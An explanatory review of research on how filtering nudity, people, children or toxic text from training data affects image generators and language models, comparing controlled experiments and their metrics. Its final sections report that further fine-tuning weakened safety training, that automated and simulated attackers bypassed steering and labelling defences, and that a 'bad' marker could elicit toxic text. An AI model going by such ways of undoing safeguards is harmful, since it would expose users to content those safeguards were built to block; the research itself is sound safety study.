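The episode is also a reason for caution about Stable Diffusion 2.1, because a developer's general impression of quality, favorable or unfavorable, is weak evidence about anatomy. Stability AI's own testing before launch had suggested that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was in most cases much better than SDXL, but users found the problem with bodies within hours.

### What OpenAI measured in DALL·E 2

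OpenAI's 2022 comparison of two GLIDE models is better evidence because only the filter differed between them. However, it measured how often the models drew women, but not how well.

Most of the images that OpenAI's final filters removed were harmless, even though the company built the filters with some care. It began with a few hundred examples of each kind of image. To reduce false positives, it had people label images that the classifier had flagged, then used those labels to train it further. To find unsafe images that the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data, noted the unsafe examples they tended to miss, and searched the full collection for similar images.

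The filters screened only images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI could compare word counts before and after filtering. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common at first, their drops of 14% and 6% would leave about 91 mentions of "woman" for every 100 of "man". That imbalance is much smaller than the one in the filtered model's pictures of chief executives, which showed almost entirely men. The filters may have removed an especially large share of pictures of women in office clothes, or the generator may exaggerate small imbalances in its training data. OpenAI's figures are not detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

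Reweighting the images that remained after filtering largely corrected the word counts. The two GLIDE copies would also have been ideal for testing how well they rendered anatomy, but OpenAI reported only that the filtered copy generally produced less explicit material and was more biased.

OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for DALL·E 3 and found the opposite bias in the early version, which tended to produce images of white, young and female people for its first testers. Differences in who the users were and what they requested may partly explain this. The early version also sometimes produced suggestive images from harmless prompts, including one about a picnic in a park. Because the relaxed training filter left more for later safeguards to catch, OpenAI added a classifier that checks finished images and a method that steers a second attempt away from nudity. On a set of prompts designed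 to provoke suggestive images, the rate fell to 0.7%.

### Do image models need nudes because art students do?

After the launch of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, some users argued that image generators need nudes in their training data for the same reason that art students draw nude models. Students do this even if they only intend to paint clothed people, because clothing hides the body structure that determines how it hangs.

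Life drawing shows that nudes are an efficient way for people to learn anatomy, but not that they are necessary. It is also a weak analogy for training an image generator. A student may make a few hundred careful drawings, so it matters a lot how much each one teaches. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium trained on a billion images. Even if only a small share of those were of swimmers, dancers and gymnasts, they would show elbows, knees and shoulders from every angle, far more often than any art student sees them.

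A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Nudes may make some features of bodies easier to learn, and the loss from removing them would then depend on how many other pictures show the same features. An over-cautious filter would increase the loss by also removing some of those other pictures, such as pictures of swimmers. This could explain why the filter's threshold mattered so much in Stable Diffusion 2.0, even if no model needs pornography.

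The location of the errors also counts against the strong version. Hands and faces are bare in ordinary photographs, so a model that lacked only nudes should struggle with torsos and hips but draw fingers about as well as before. Users of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, however, complained about mangled hands as well as misplaced limbs. Maier's theory that a lack of genitals in the training images makes a model worse at drawing fingers would require it to depend on a rarely photographed body part to learn one that appears in a huge number of pictures, which is possible but would need evidence.

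The limited evidence suggests that models are bad at drawing the specific things they have rarely seen. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, a 2024 safety analysis of Stable Diffusion models, found that the models it tested readily produced nudity but drew nude men much less accurately than nude women. About 54% of the nude male images stopped at the waist, while only 18% of the female ones covered or omitted the genitals. The male images that did show genitals often mixed male and female anatomy. The researchers infer from the images that the training data contained more female nudity than male, which is likely, but they did not measure it. The results are consistent with a shortage of examples and don't require that the damage spread to other anatomy, such as fingers.

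A direct test would train the same generator with and without nude images, then score how well each version draws clothed bodies. The controlled experiment by Friedrich and colleagues did not score clothed bodies.

### Anatomy in the image models of 2025 and 2026

Stable Diffusion 2.1 may show that a nudity filter does not inevitably ruin anatomy. Its filter still removed the most explicit pictures, yet its developer reported that the model drew people very well. This is again the developer's own assessment, and even if it is right, the model might have drawn people slightly better without the filter. More recent studies measure anatomy, but they compare finished products and do not vary the filter.

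Those studies show that image generators still have trouble with bodies. *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, an August 2026 study, had 23 people look for defects in 600 pictures from Midjourney, Google's Imagen and Black Forest Labs' FLUX. They found no defects in 136 pictures of objects and scenes, but in only 18 of people and hands. Imagen had the most flawless pictures, nearly 70, but half of its output looked artificial. Midjourney's pictures looked more realistic but more often had details wrong, while FLUX was good at objects and poor at people, hands and scenes.

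*SalArt-VQA* (2026) collects conspicuous faults in generated pictures, and the faults selected for it were most often in hands and limbs. Because the collection was built around faults, it can't show how often generators make them. But if several companies' models have trouble with hands, a mangled hand alone is poor evidence of a nudity filter. Hands have many joints and take many shapes, and viewers notice a sixth finger at once. Blaming the filter would require showing that a filtered model makes more of these errors than an otherwise similar unfiltered one.

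Researchers now have better tools for measuring anatomical errors in generated images. *MagicMirror* (2025) puts abnormal human anatomy in its own category, separate from faults in lighting or materials. *Mage-Flow* (2026) scores faces, hands and bodies separately, and checks for details such as five distinct fingers on each visible hand. However, it automatically gives a picture with no visible hand a 1 for hands, so a model that usually places hands behind backs or outside the frame could score well without being able to draw them. A study of filtering would have to use prompts that require hands, or count only the pictures that show them.

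Developers can also work on anatomy after pretraining. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, published in May 2026, uses preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse pictures. An automated check looks for faults such as impossibly bent joints, extra limbs, and limbs that merge into furniture, then gives a yes-or-no verdict with a brief reason. Such training could improve how a model draws bodies without any change to its nudity filter, so good anatomy in a finished product does not show how much the filter harmed the model. Preference training does not always fix anatomy, since Stable Diffusion 3 Medium learned from three million preference images and still drew mangled bodies.

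## Image models trained from scratch with and without a concept

Training the same image generator twice, once with a concept in its data and once without, avoids most of the problems with comparing released products. Few groups have done this with a safety filter. The filters they tested range from one that deleted every picture of a person to one that deleted about 1% of the data.

### GLIDE, a generator trained without people

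OpenAI worried that its 3.5-billion-parameter image generator, GLIDE, would make deepfakes easy, so it released only a 300-million-parameter version trained on filtered data. The researchers removed people, violent objects and some hate symbols from that data (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021, *GLIDE*). They labelled several thousand random pictures, trained a classifier on them, and set the threshold to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people. The original collection held several hundred million captioned pictures. According to OpenAI's model card, about 67 million were left.

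Testers could not get the filtered model to produce a recognisable human. To find out whether training the large model had been worthwhile, Nichol and colleagues also trained a model of the same size, with the same settings, on OpenAI's full in-house data. This model was much better at combining unusual ideas, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. It also drew better orange triangles and recycling symbols, which the filters were not meant to remove. Nichol and colleagues think the filtered model did worse because it had less data. Over-removal is another possibility, because the classifier for hate symbols was trained on only two symbols, and they don't report how many harmless ones it deleted.

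The comparison can't isolate the effect of removing people, since the two models were trained on largely different image collections. It also relied on looking at samples. OpenAI published no quality scores for the filtered model because the usual test prompts often ask for people, which the model could not draw. The damage from a filter this broad is noticeable without a sensitive test, but a narrower filter might harm only a few kinds of picture, and the choice of test would then matter much more.

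### A filter that removed 1.2% of the pictures

Friedrich and colleagues used a much cleaner design. They trained an image generator with 1.2 billion parameters on about 8 million captioned pictures. A safety classifier, LlavaGuard, had flagged 96,000 of these (1.2%) as unsafe in nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and disasters. They trained one version on all the pictures and another on only the unflagged ones. For two more versions, they repeated the flagged pictures to make up 5% or 9.6% of the data. They also trained versions on smaller collections, one with only 100,000 pictures.

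Each version then drew 30,000 pictures from the captions in COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The researchers scored the results in three main ways:

- FID compares the generated pictures, as a group, with real photographs. Lower is better.
- CLIPscore uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to rate how well each picture fits its caption. Higher is better.
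- ImageReward predicts how much people would like each picture, based on past human rankings. Higher is better.

| Training pictures | Flagged as unsafe | FID | CLIPscore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0% | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 |
| 8 million | 1.2% | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.191 |
| 8 million | 5% | 28.0 | 0.261 | −1.189 |
| 8 million | 9.6% | 27.7 | 0.260 | −1.214 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 26.5 | 0.256 | −1.209 |

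Friedrich and colleagues conclude that filtering is "effectively free", and the scores support this for the general quality of everyday scenes. The filtered model had the lowest ImageReward, and filtering also lowered that score very slightly (by 0.005 and 0.004) when the researchers repeated the comparison with two other text encoders. But the score doesn't rise steadily with the share of unsafe pictures, so the differences may well be noise. Retraining the filtered and unfiltered models with four more random seeds would have helped to settle this, but the researchers reported only how often those models produced unsafe pictures.

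The experiment is much weaker evidence that filtering nudity leaves anatomy unharmed. Nudity was only one of nine categories within the 1.2%, so the filter removed few nudes. The version with 9.6% unsafe pictures adds little evidence, because its training data repeated the same 96,000 flagged pictures about nine times rather than adding new bodies or poses.

The filtered model could still draw nudes. On a set of prompts mostly designed to provoke unsafe pictures, nudity made up 2.7% of its output, compared with 4.5% for the model trained on everything. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the remaining unsafe output to the text encoder, which was trained on unfiltered web data. LlavaGuard may also have missed some nudes in the training data, since three other safety classifiers agreed with it on only 62% to 70% of a sample of the training pictures. The filtered model's training data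 therefore probably contained less nudity than the other model's, but may still have contained some.

Another problem is that the training pictures came largely from two other image generators, FLUX and Midjourney, which had already learned to draw people, perhaps partly from nudes. The filtered model could have learned anatomy indirectly from their pictures of clothed people. A developer who filters photographs from the web might see a larger loss.

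### What FID, CLIPscore and ImageReward can miss

The version trained on 100,000 pictures had about one eightieth of the data, yet its FID was better than that of the full-sized models. FID is therefore unlikely to detect the loss of one picture in 80. Another measure compares pictures using a different network's features. On the prompts designed to provoke unsafe pictures, it showed the distance from the reference pictures rising from 36.4 to 71.1 for the smaller dataset, which Friedrich and colleagues interpret as a loss of variety. The filtered model scored 33.1 on this measure, so it doesn't seem to have lost variety overall.

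FID's formula helps to explain why it misses local damage. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares only the mean μ and the covariance Σ (how the numbers vary together) of the real and generated sets:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_generated‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_generated − 2(Σ_real Σ_generated)^½)

FID scores a whole set of pictures rather than each one, so a sixth finger on a few hundred hands in a set of 30,000 pictures would barely change it. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images*, found that most bodily distortions cover only a small part of a picture, and they argue that FID isn't fine-grained enough to detect them.

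CLIPscore and ImageReward rate individual pictures, but they can be wrong about bodies. *IMAGINE-E* (2025), a comparison of six image generators, reports that CLIPscore and two other automatic scores differed greatly from human judgements of generated pictures of a person in the yoga position called tree pose. Nichol and colleagues had already found a more general weakness. When they used CLIP to steer GLIDE, CLIPscore rose sharply, but human judges thought that pictures made with another method matched the captions better. Nichol and colleagues suspected that the steering had exploited CLIP's mistakes.

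*BodyMetric* (Andreou, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) gives examples in which ImageReward and two similar scores were higher for a picture with an unrealistic body than for one with a realistic body. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

Even an accurate average score can miss a loss in unusual poses. Suppose a filter lowered ImageReward by one point on pictures of people bending or lying down, and 2% of the captions asked for such poses. The average would fall by 0.02, less than the 0.035 difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. But captions of everyday scenes often include people, so severe damage to bodies in general would probably have lowered the average noticeably. The results of Friedrich and colleagues are reasonable evidence against damage on that scale, but not against a loss in unusual poses. Their appendix adds repeated runs, further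 training and more quality scores, but no test of anatomy or poses.

### A filter that removed pictures of children

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested specific harmless concepts as part of their study of a child-safety measure that removes all pictures of children from the training data. They used the architecture of the first Stable Diffusion models and two collections of web pictures. CC3M has 2.3 million pictures with carefully cleaned captions, and more than half show no people. LAION-Face has 34.3 million pictures, all with a detectable face. The models trained on filtered and unfiltered data had the same settings, starting weights and order of training data.

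The filter removed about 27% of each collection, far more than the share that showed children. Only about 7% of CC3M's pictures show children, so roughly three in four of the pictures removed from it had no children in them. The filter applied a model to each picture and its caption, and also searched for words associated with children. The search matched parts of words, so "brat" also flagged captions containing "celebration".

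Creţu and colleagues then gave each model the prompts "playground", "mother" and "woman" 50 times each. At least three people rated every picture. The table gives the estimated effect of filtering, adjusted for differences such as picture quality. Effects marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Prompt | What people rated | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| "playground" | Confidence that it shows a playground (7-point scale) | −0.35 (n.s.) | −2.28 |
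| "mother" | Confidence that it shows an adult woman (7-point scale) | +1.01 | +0.30 (n.s.) |
| "mother" | Apparent age | +12.5 years | +8.8 years |
| "mother" | Odds of looking like art or a doll | × 2.42 (n.s.) | × 3.66 |
| "woman" | Confidence that it shows an adult woman (7-point scale) | −0.15 (n.s.) | −0.24 (n.s.) |
| "woman" | Apparent age | −6.3 years (n.s.) | +2.8 years (n.s.) |
| "woman" | Odds of looking like art or a doll | × 0.91 (n.s.) | × 2.15 |

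The playground result on LAION-Face shows the clearest loss. Creţu and colleagues suggest that the filter removed most of the playground pictures in LAION-Face, because every picture in that collection contains a face and the faces in playgrounds are mostly children's. CC3M has many pictures without people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained for the model to learn what a playground looks like. If so, the damage came from removing pictures that showed both children and playgrounds, and its size depended on whether the collection had other pictures of playgrounds.

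The "mother" results look more like the effect of a change in the training data's proportions. A photograph of a young mother often includes her child, so the filter would remove it and leave a larger share of older mothers. One-word prompts show what a model draws by default. A user who asked for "a 25-year-old mother" might still get one, but Creţu and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest that mothers became easier to draw on CC3M because fewer training pictures also contained children. A simpler explanation may be that raters, who judged whether the picture showed a woman aged 18 or over, were more confident about someone who looked 12 years older.

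There is little evidence of harm for the prompt "woman". Creţu and colleagues say in their introduction that filtering made it harder to get young women from this prompt, but their age estimates show no significant change on either collection. The only significant effect was that the LAION-Face model more often produced something like a painting or a doll.

To find out how much of the damage came from wrongly removing childless pictures, the researchers trained more models with a more precise filter. On LAION-Face, it cut the share of childless pictures wrongly flagged from 18.1% to 7.8%, while detecting children at almost the same rate. In the new models' pictures, mothers were no longer significantly older and women no longer looked more like art or dolls, which suggests that the wrongly removed pictures had caused both changes. Pictures of playgrounds were still much worse than the unfiltered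 model's (−1.78), as one would expect if that model had learned about playgrounds from pictures that the filter correctly removed.

On CC3M, however, the more precise filter made pictures of playgrounds significantly worse (−0.92), although the original filter had not. There is no obvious reason why deleting fewer harmless pictures would do this. Chance variation between training runs is a plausible explanation, since Creţu and colleagues trained only one model with each filter. Friedrich and colleagues found considerable variation across five training runs of their filtered model, with the average share of unsafe pictures ranging from 14.5% to 19.3%. The decline for playgrounds on LAION-Face is more convincing because it was large and appeared with both filters.

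### Steady averages and local losses

The two recent studies don't contradict each other. Creţu and colleagues also measured average quality, using CMMD, a newer alternative to FID. For the filtered LAION-Face model, CMMD did not change significantly on any of four test sets, and on three it improved slightly, for example from 1.199 to 1.190 (lower is better), although this model had become much worse at generating playgrounds. For the filtered CC3M model, CMMD worsened significantly on two of the four test sets, by about 3% and 5%, but the drop for playgrounds was not significant. A change in average quality is therefore not a reliable sign of whether filtering has damaged a particular neighbouring concept.

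The model in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment does not necessarily have a hidden loss this large, because their filter removed a far smaller share of the data. It would get much worse at depicting a harmless subject only if the filter removed a large share of the pictures of that subject. Counting captions about wrestling, swimming or breastfeeding before and after filtering would show whether any of these subjects lost that much.

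### The missing experiment on nudity and anatomy

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that trains image generators from scratch on images with and without nudity and measures how well they draw clothed bodies. OpenAI's 2022 comparison of two GLIDE models came close but did not measure anatomy.

A good experiment would use real photographs and at least four training sets:

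- all the pictures;
- all except nudes that people had identified by hand;
- all except everything flagged by a strict automatic filter;
- all except a random selection of clothed people, equal in number to the nudes.

If the second model drew clothed bodies worse than the fourth, nudes would have contributed something to training that an equal number of other pictures of people did not. Any further loss in the third model would suggest over-removal. The prompts should require visible hands and a range of poses, including lying down, bending and climbing.

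Researchers can already score the results. Andreou and colleagues built a measure of how realistic a body looks, using about 30,000 generated pictures rated by trained annotators. Ma and colleagues built a detector for extra, missing, deformed and fused body parts, along with 500 test prompts. They found distortions in nearly half of the pictures from four popular generators.

At an error rate near 50%, 500 pictures from each model would be too few. The standard error of the difference between two models would be about 3.2 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real loss of five points. With 5,000 pictures from each, the standard error would be about one point. Each version would also need several training runs, because results vary between random seeds.

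The computing time should not be prohibitive. Friedrich and colleagues completed 21 training runs in about 2,581 hours on H100 chips, or roughly 123 hours per run. They have also released their trained models to researchers, so anyone with access could start by testing the filtered and unfiltered versions on prompts about bodies, without training new models.

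## Toxicity filtering in language models

Researchers have measured the collateral effects of filtering more directly in language models than in image generators. The filters target toxic text, which most studies define as language so rude or unreasonable that it might drive someone out of a discussion. Toxic text is entangled with, among other things, harmless writing by and about minority groups and the ability to recognise an insult.

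### What the early filters removed

Many early language models were trained on C4, a collection of web pages from April 2019. To keep out offensive language, its makers deleted every page that contained a word from a blocklist originally made to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The blocklist had removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so the deleted pages were longer on average than those kept.

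Much of this material was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist also removed 42% of the pages in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These dialect labels are rough because the program that assigned them was trained on tweets, not web pages. In a small sample checked by hand, 36% of the deleted pages that mentioned "gay" and 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. These results are clear evidence of over-removal, but Dodge and colleagues trained no models, so they didn't measure how much worse it would make one.

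In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured losses from detoxifying a finished model, GPT-2, rather than from filtering its training data. They tested several methods, such as further training on harmless comments and steering the model's output with a toxicity classifier. One steering method roughly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but raised it 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger detoxification widened such gaps. Before detoxification with another method, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and at that method's strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high.

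Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all these methods relied on. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and abusive comments often mention minority groups. A classifier trained on these labels therefore learns to treat both the dialect and the group names as signs of toxicity. A training-data filter built on the same labels would make the same mistakes.

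Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested such filters in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They scored C4 documents with Perspective, a classifier for online comments that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. Filters that removed documents scoring above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively. Only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or higher. If those are the toxic documents, fewer than 1% of the documents removed by the strictest filter were toxic.

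The models had 1.4 billion parameters and trained for the same number of steps. Given a toxic prompt, the unfiltered model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts 87% of the time, compared with 41% for the most strictly filtered model. The strict filter also worsened general performance, raising loss on the least toxic documents from 2.30 to 2.47 and lowering accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 50.1% to 34.9%. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

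Filtering raised the model's loss more on text by or about minority groups than on other text. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more on text about female actors. It also raised the loss more on African-American English than on White-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest to predict before filtering and had the largest increase in loss afterward.

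Over-removal is the most likely cause of these gaps, since Perspective gave high toxicity scores to tweets in African-American English more often. But that dialect made up only 0.07% of C4 before filtering, and a rare dialect might be among the first things a model loses after any cut this large. Training another model on a random 22% of C4 would have helped separate the two explanations. Scarcity is a less convincing explanation for the Hispanic-American result, because the model trained on unfiltered C4 predicted that text well.

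Differences in loss can also understate the damage. Suppose a filter on a model's finished output accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. Welbl and colleagues prove that the loss per token on a text of n tokens can then rise by at most

−ln(ε) ÷ n

If the filter makes a harmless 100-token passage a hundred times less likely to appear, the average loss per token on that passage rises by no more than ln(100) ÷ 100, or about 0.05. Few readers would notice this rise, even though the passage had almost disappeared from the model's output. The proof doesn't cover training filters, but Welbl and colleagues warn that they could cause the same problem.

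The toxicity scores became less reliable too. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Human raters found that most of the highest-scoring continuations from heavily detoxified models were not toxic. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that judges success by Perspective scores alone.

### Recognising toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to compare ways of choosing data. For toxicity, they filtered a version of C4 made without the blocklist, and the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes books, code and research papers. They removed documents with Perspective scores above a threshold, and tried five thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

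The table gives their C4 results as percentage changes from the unfiltered model. Toxic output covers text the models wrote in response to provocative prompts. Recognition is an average over four tests of spotting toxic language, and question answering is an average over a range of subjects.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes scores below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
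| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removes scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Removes scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Removes scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Removes scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Removes scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Recognition fell only slightly until the strictest filter, which affected some tests much more than others. With that filter, the score fell from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, whose examples are deliberately difficult. Most of the DynaHate loss disappears when scores are averaged over both kinds of test. The pattern was the same on the Pile but the changes were smaller, with the strictest filter cutting toxic output by 31.1% and recognition by 2.7%.

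These losses remained after every model had trained on labelled examples from each test, so this training didn't fully make up for the missing text.

Lost contrast is still the best explanation for the drop in recognition. A shortage of data doesn't easily explain it, because a filter that removed low-quality pages discarded more than half of C4 and improved recognition. The inverse filter gave the best result on all four recognition tests, although it only raised the share of toxic text in the data and added no new toxic text.

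The cause of the drop in question answering is less clear. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have had less data, but the inverse filter removed 8% of the data and improved the answers, while the filter at 0.9 removed 5% and made them slightly worse. Part of the cause is probably that some of the removed text was both toxic and useful for question answering. Books contained more profanity and sexual material than other parts of the Pile, but they also ranked among its best-written text. When they removed only the books, toxic output fell by 6.2%, recognition by 1.3% and question answering by 2.7%.

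### Adding 4chan posts to the training data

Instead of asking how much toxic text a developer can safely remove, Li and colleagues tested whether adding some would make a model easier to correct later. They started with the toy model of entanglement inside a network mentioned earlier. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions that represent concepts have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept i by its largest overlap with any other concept:

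entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the result is 0 for a concept at right angles to all the others and 1 for a concept that lies on the same line as another. When N concepts share M dimensions, the most entangled one must score at least

√((N − M) ÷ ((N − 1) × M))

The toy network had four dimensions for 12 concepts, each of which was a repeating sequence of symbols. The minimum entanglement score was therefore √(8 ÷ 44), or about 0.43, but most concepts scored about 0.8. Li and colleagues made some sequences rarer and trained the network ten times at each level of rarity. The rare sequences were more entangled than the common ones, and the difference shrank as they added more examples of the rare sequences. By analogy, a language model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity in a direction that mostly represents something else.

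To test this in a language model, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the mixtures of C4 and 4chan posts described earlier, raising the share of 4chan in steps of five points and training each mixture twice. They then fitted probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish toxic from harmless text using only the activity of one small part of the network. Probes were more accurate on the model with 25% 4chan posts than on the clean model, by an average of about one percentage point. The 4chan model also had more parts where probes were very accurate, which matters more than the average because steering uses only the best parts.

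Inference-time intervention, the steering method, shifts the activity of 30 selected parts of the model away from toxicity as it generates text. The table compares the clean model with the model trained on the 10% mixture. Toxicity scores come from Perspective and range from 0 to 100. RealToxicityPrompts is a set of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic completions.

| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
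|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic without steering, but with steering it was less toxic than a model trained only on clean data, at every steering strength. Toxicity after steering was lowest when the posts made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level.

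Comparing the models at the same steering strength overstates the advantage of the model trained on the mixture, because strong steering raised its loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by only 0.28. Comparing them at similar losses is fairer. With medium steering, the mixture-trained model had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At those settings, it was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, it had a lower loss than the clean model with medium steering, was much less toxic on ToxiGen, and was about as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The advantage therefore holds on ToxiGen but is small or absent on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues also used ToxiGen text to fit their probes, which may have helped on that test.

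The higher loss doesn't quite fit the toy model either. If toxicity were less entangled with other concepts, removing it should have hurt performance on ordinary text less. Perhaps the same setting has a stronger effect on a more prominent feature.

The benefit extended beyond steering to preference training on pairs of answers. After this training, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the 10% mixture, with almost no difference in loss. The best share was 10% or 15%, depending on the test. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gained much less, with toxicity dropping from 28.0 to 25.8.

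### Must a model know toxicity to avoid it?

Li and colleagues compare a toxic model to a person who gives offence without realising it, because they don't know the many ways in which a remark can hurt. Their case for keeping toxic data depends on four claims:

1. A model that has read more toxic text represents toxicity more clearly.
2. Later correction works through that representation, so a clearer one makes the correction more effective.
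3. The improvement outweighs the extra toxicity that the model learns from the data.
4. The developer applies the correction to every copy in use, and the correction lasts.

There is good evidence that models represent toxicity more clearly after training on more of it. The probe results and the recognition scores of Longpre and colleagues both support this. Welbl and colleagues also found that a toxicity classifier built on the internal activity of their strictly filtered model had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model.

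It's less certain that this makes correction more effective in general. Welbl and colleagues also steered their models, using a different method that also relies on the model's representation of toxicity. On toxic prompts, steering cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 87% to 76% in the unfiltered model and from 41% to 37% in the strictly filtered one, which remained much less toxic. C4 contains very little toxic text even before filtering, so the benefit may appear only when a model is trained on far more of it. If so, a developer could not get the benefit just by switching off the filter. Even in GPT-2's training data, which was more toxic than C4, only 4.3% of documents scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity.

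Another weakness is that Olmo-1B is tiny by current standards. The test versions scored only 31% to 33% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. Larger networks also have more room for concepts. In the toy model, the minimum entanglement for a very large number of concepts is about 1 ÷ √M, where M is the number of dimensions. That is only 0.03 for the 1,024 dimensions that Li and colleagues give for Olmo-1B. Crowding alone therefore doesn't force much overlap on real networks, though they may be far more entangled than they have to be, as the toy network was.

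All the toxic text came from one extreme source, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Apart from their toxicity, its posts differ from C4 in being short, conversational, full of slang, and mostly about politics. A mixture of C4 and posts from a polite forum would have shown how much of the effect came from toxicity. Without that comparison, it is also hard to interpret the small rise in MMLU scores, from 31.2% to 32.8%, as the share of 4chan posts grew to 20%.

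The most serious practical objection is that the developer has to rely on the correction. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the steering, and the model trained on the 10% mixture is then considerably more toxic than a clean model. Further training can also weaken a correction. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used safety training to bring a standard model's compliance with harmful requests close to zero. A little further training on harmless school mathematics then nearly quadrupled the rate. Li and colleagues did not test whether such training would weaken their corrections.

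With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of requests to the model trained on the 10% mixture and 46% of requests to the clean model. With only 200 requests, the standard error of the difference is about five points, so the first model's advantage could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models.

Maini and colleagues provide some independent support for the idea that a model must be trained on unsafe content to learn to avoid it. They trained one model on ordinary web data and another on only the pages that their classifier rated completely safe. After both had received the same safety training and extra mathematics training, the model trained on ordinary data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the one trained on safe pages with 43.8%. The researchers think the second model hadn't learned how to respond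 to unsafe patterns because its original training data contained none. That is plausible, but a five-point difference between two models may partly reflect chance variation in training.

No replication of the 4chan experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. Newer work mostly corrects models that have already been trained. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), for example, researchers built contrasting training examples from 3,000 to 20,000 ToxiGen prompts, and larger sets worked better, especially for larger models. If a few thousand examples after training are enough, a developer may not need toxic text in pretraining. Settling this would require applying the same correction to models much larger than Olmo-1B, pretrained with and without toxic data.

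### Labelling toxic text instead of removing it

A developer can also keep toxic text in the training data but mark it as toxic, so that the model learns how it differs from other text without learning to treat it as normal. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" marker before nearly every sentence, based on a toxicity classifier's score. To generate text, they started with the "good" marker and blocked the model from producing the "bad" one.

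One experiment compared labelling toxic text in the training data with ordinary training and with filtering, using models of 124 million parameters. The filtered model repeated the remaining documents so that all models trained on the same number of tokens. Labelling cut the average toxicity score of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also slightly improved accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage, whereas filtering reduced it. After fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, the labelled model performed closest to the ordinary one, followed by the filtered model. The main drawback of labelling was that the model's writing became less varied. Labelling from the start also worked better than adding labels only towards the end of training, even when that late stage used half of the data.

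The model can still produce toxic text, so someone with access to the weights could presumably elicit it with the "bad" marker. Korbak and colleagues also found that their simulated attacker kept finding more effective prompts over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off, although the labelled model remained far less toxic than the ordinary one.

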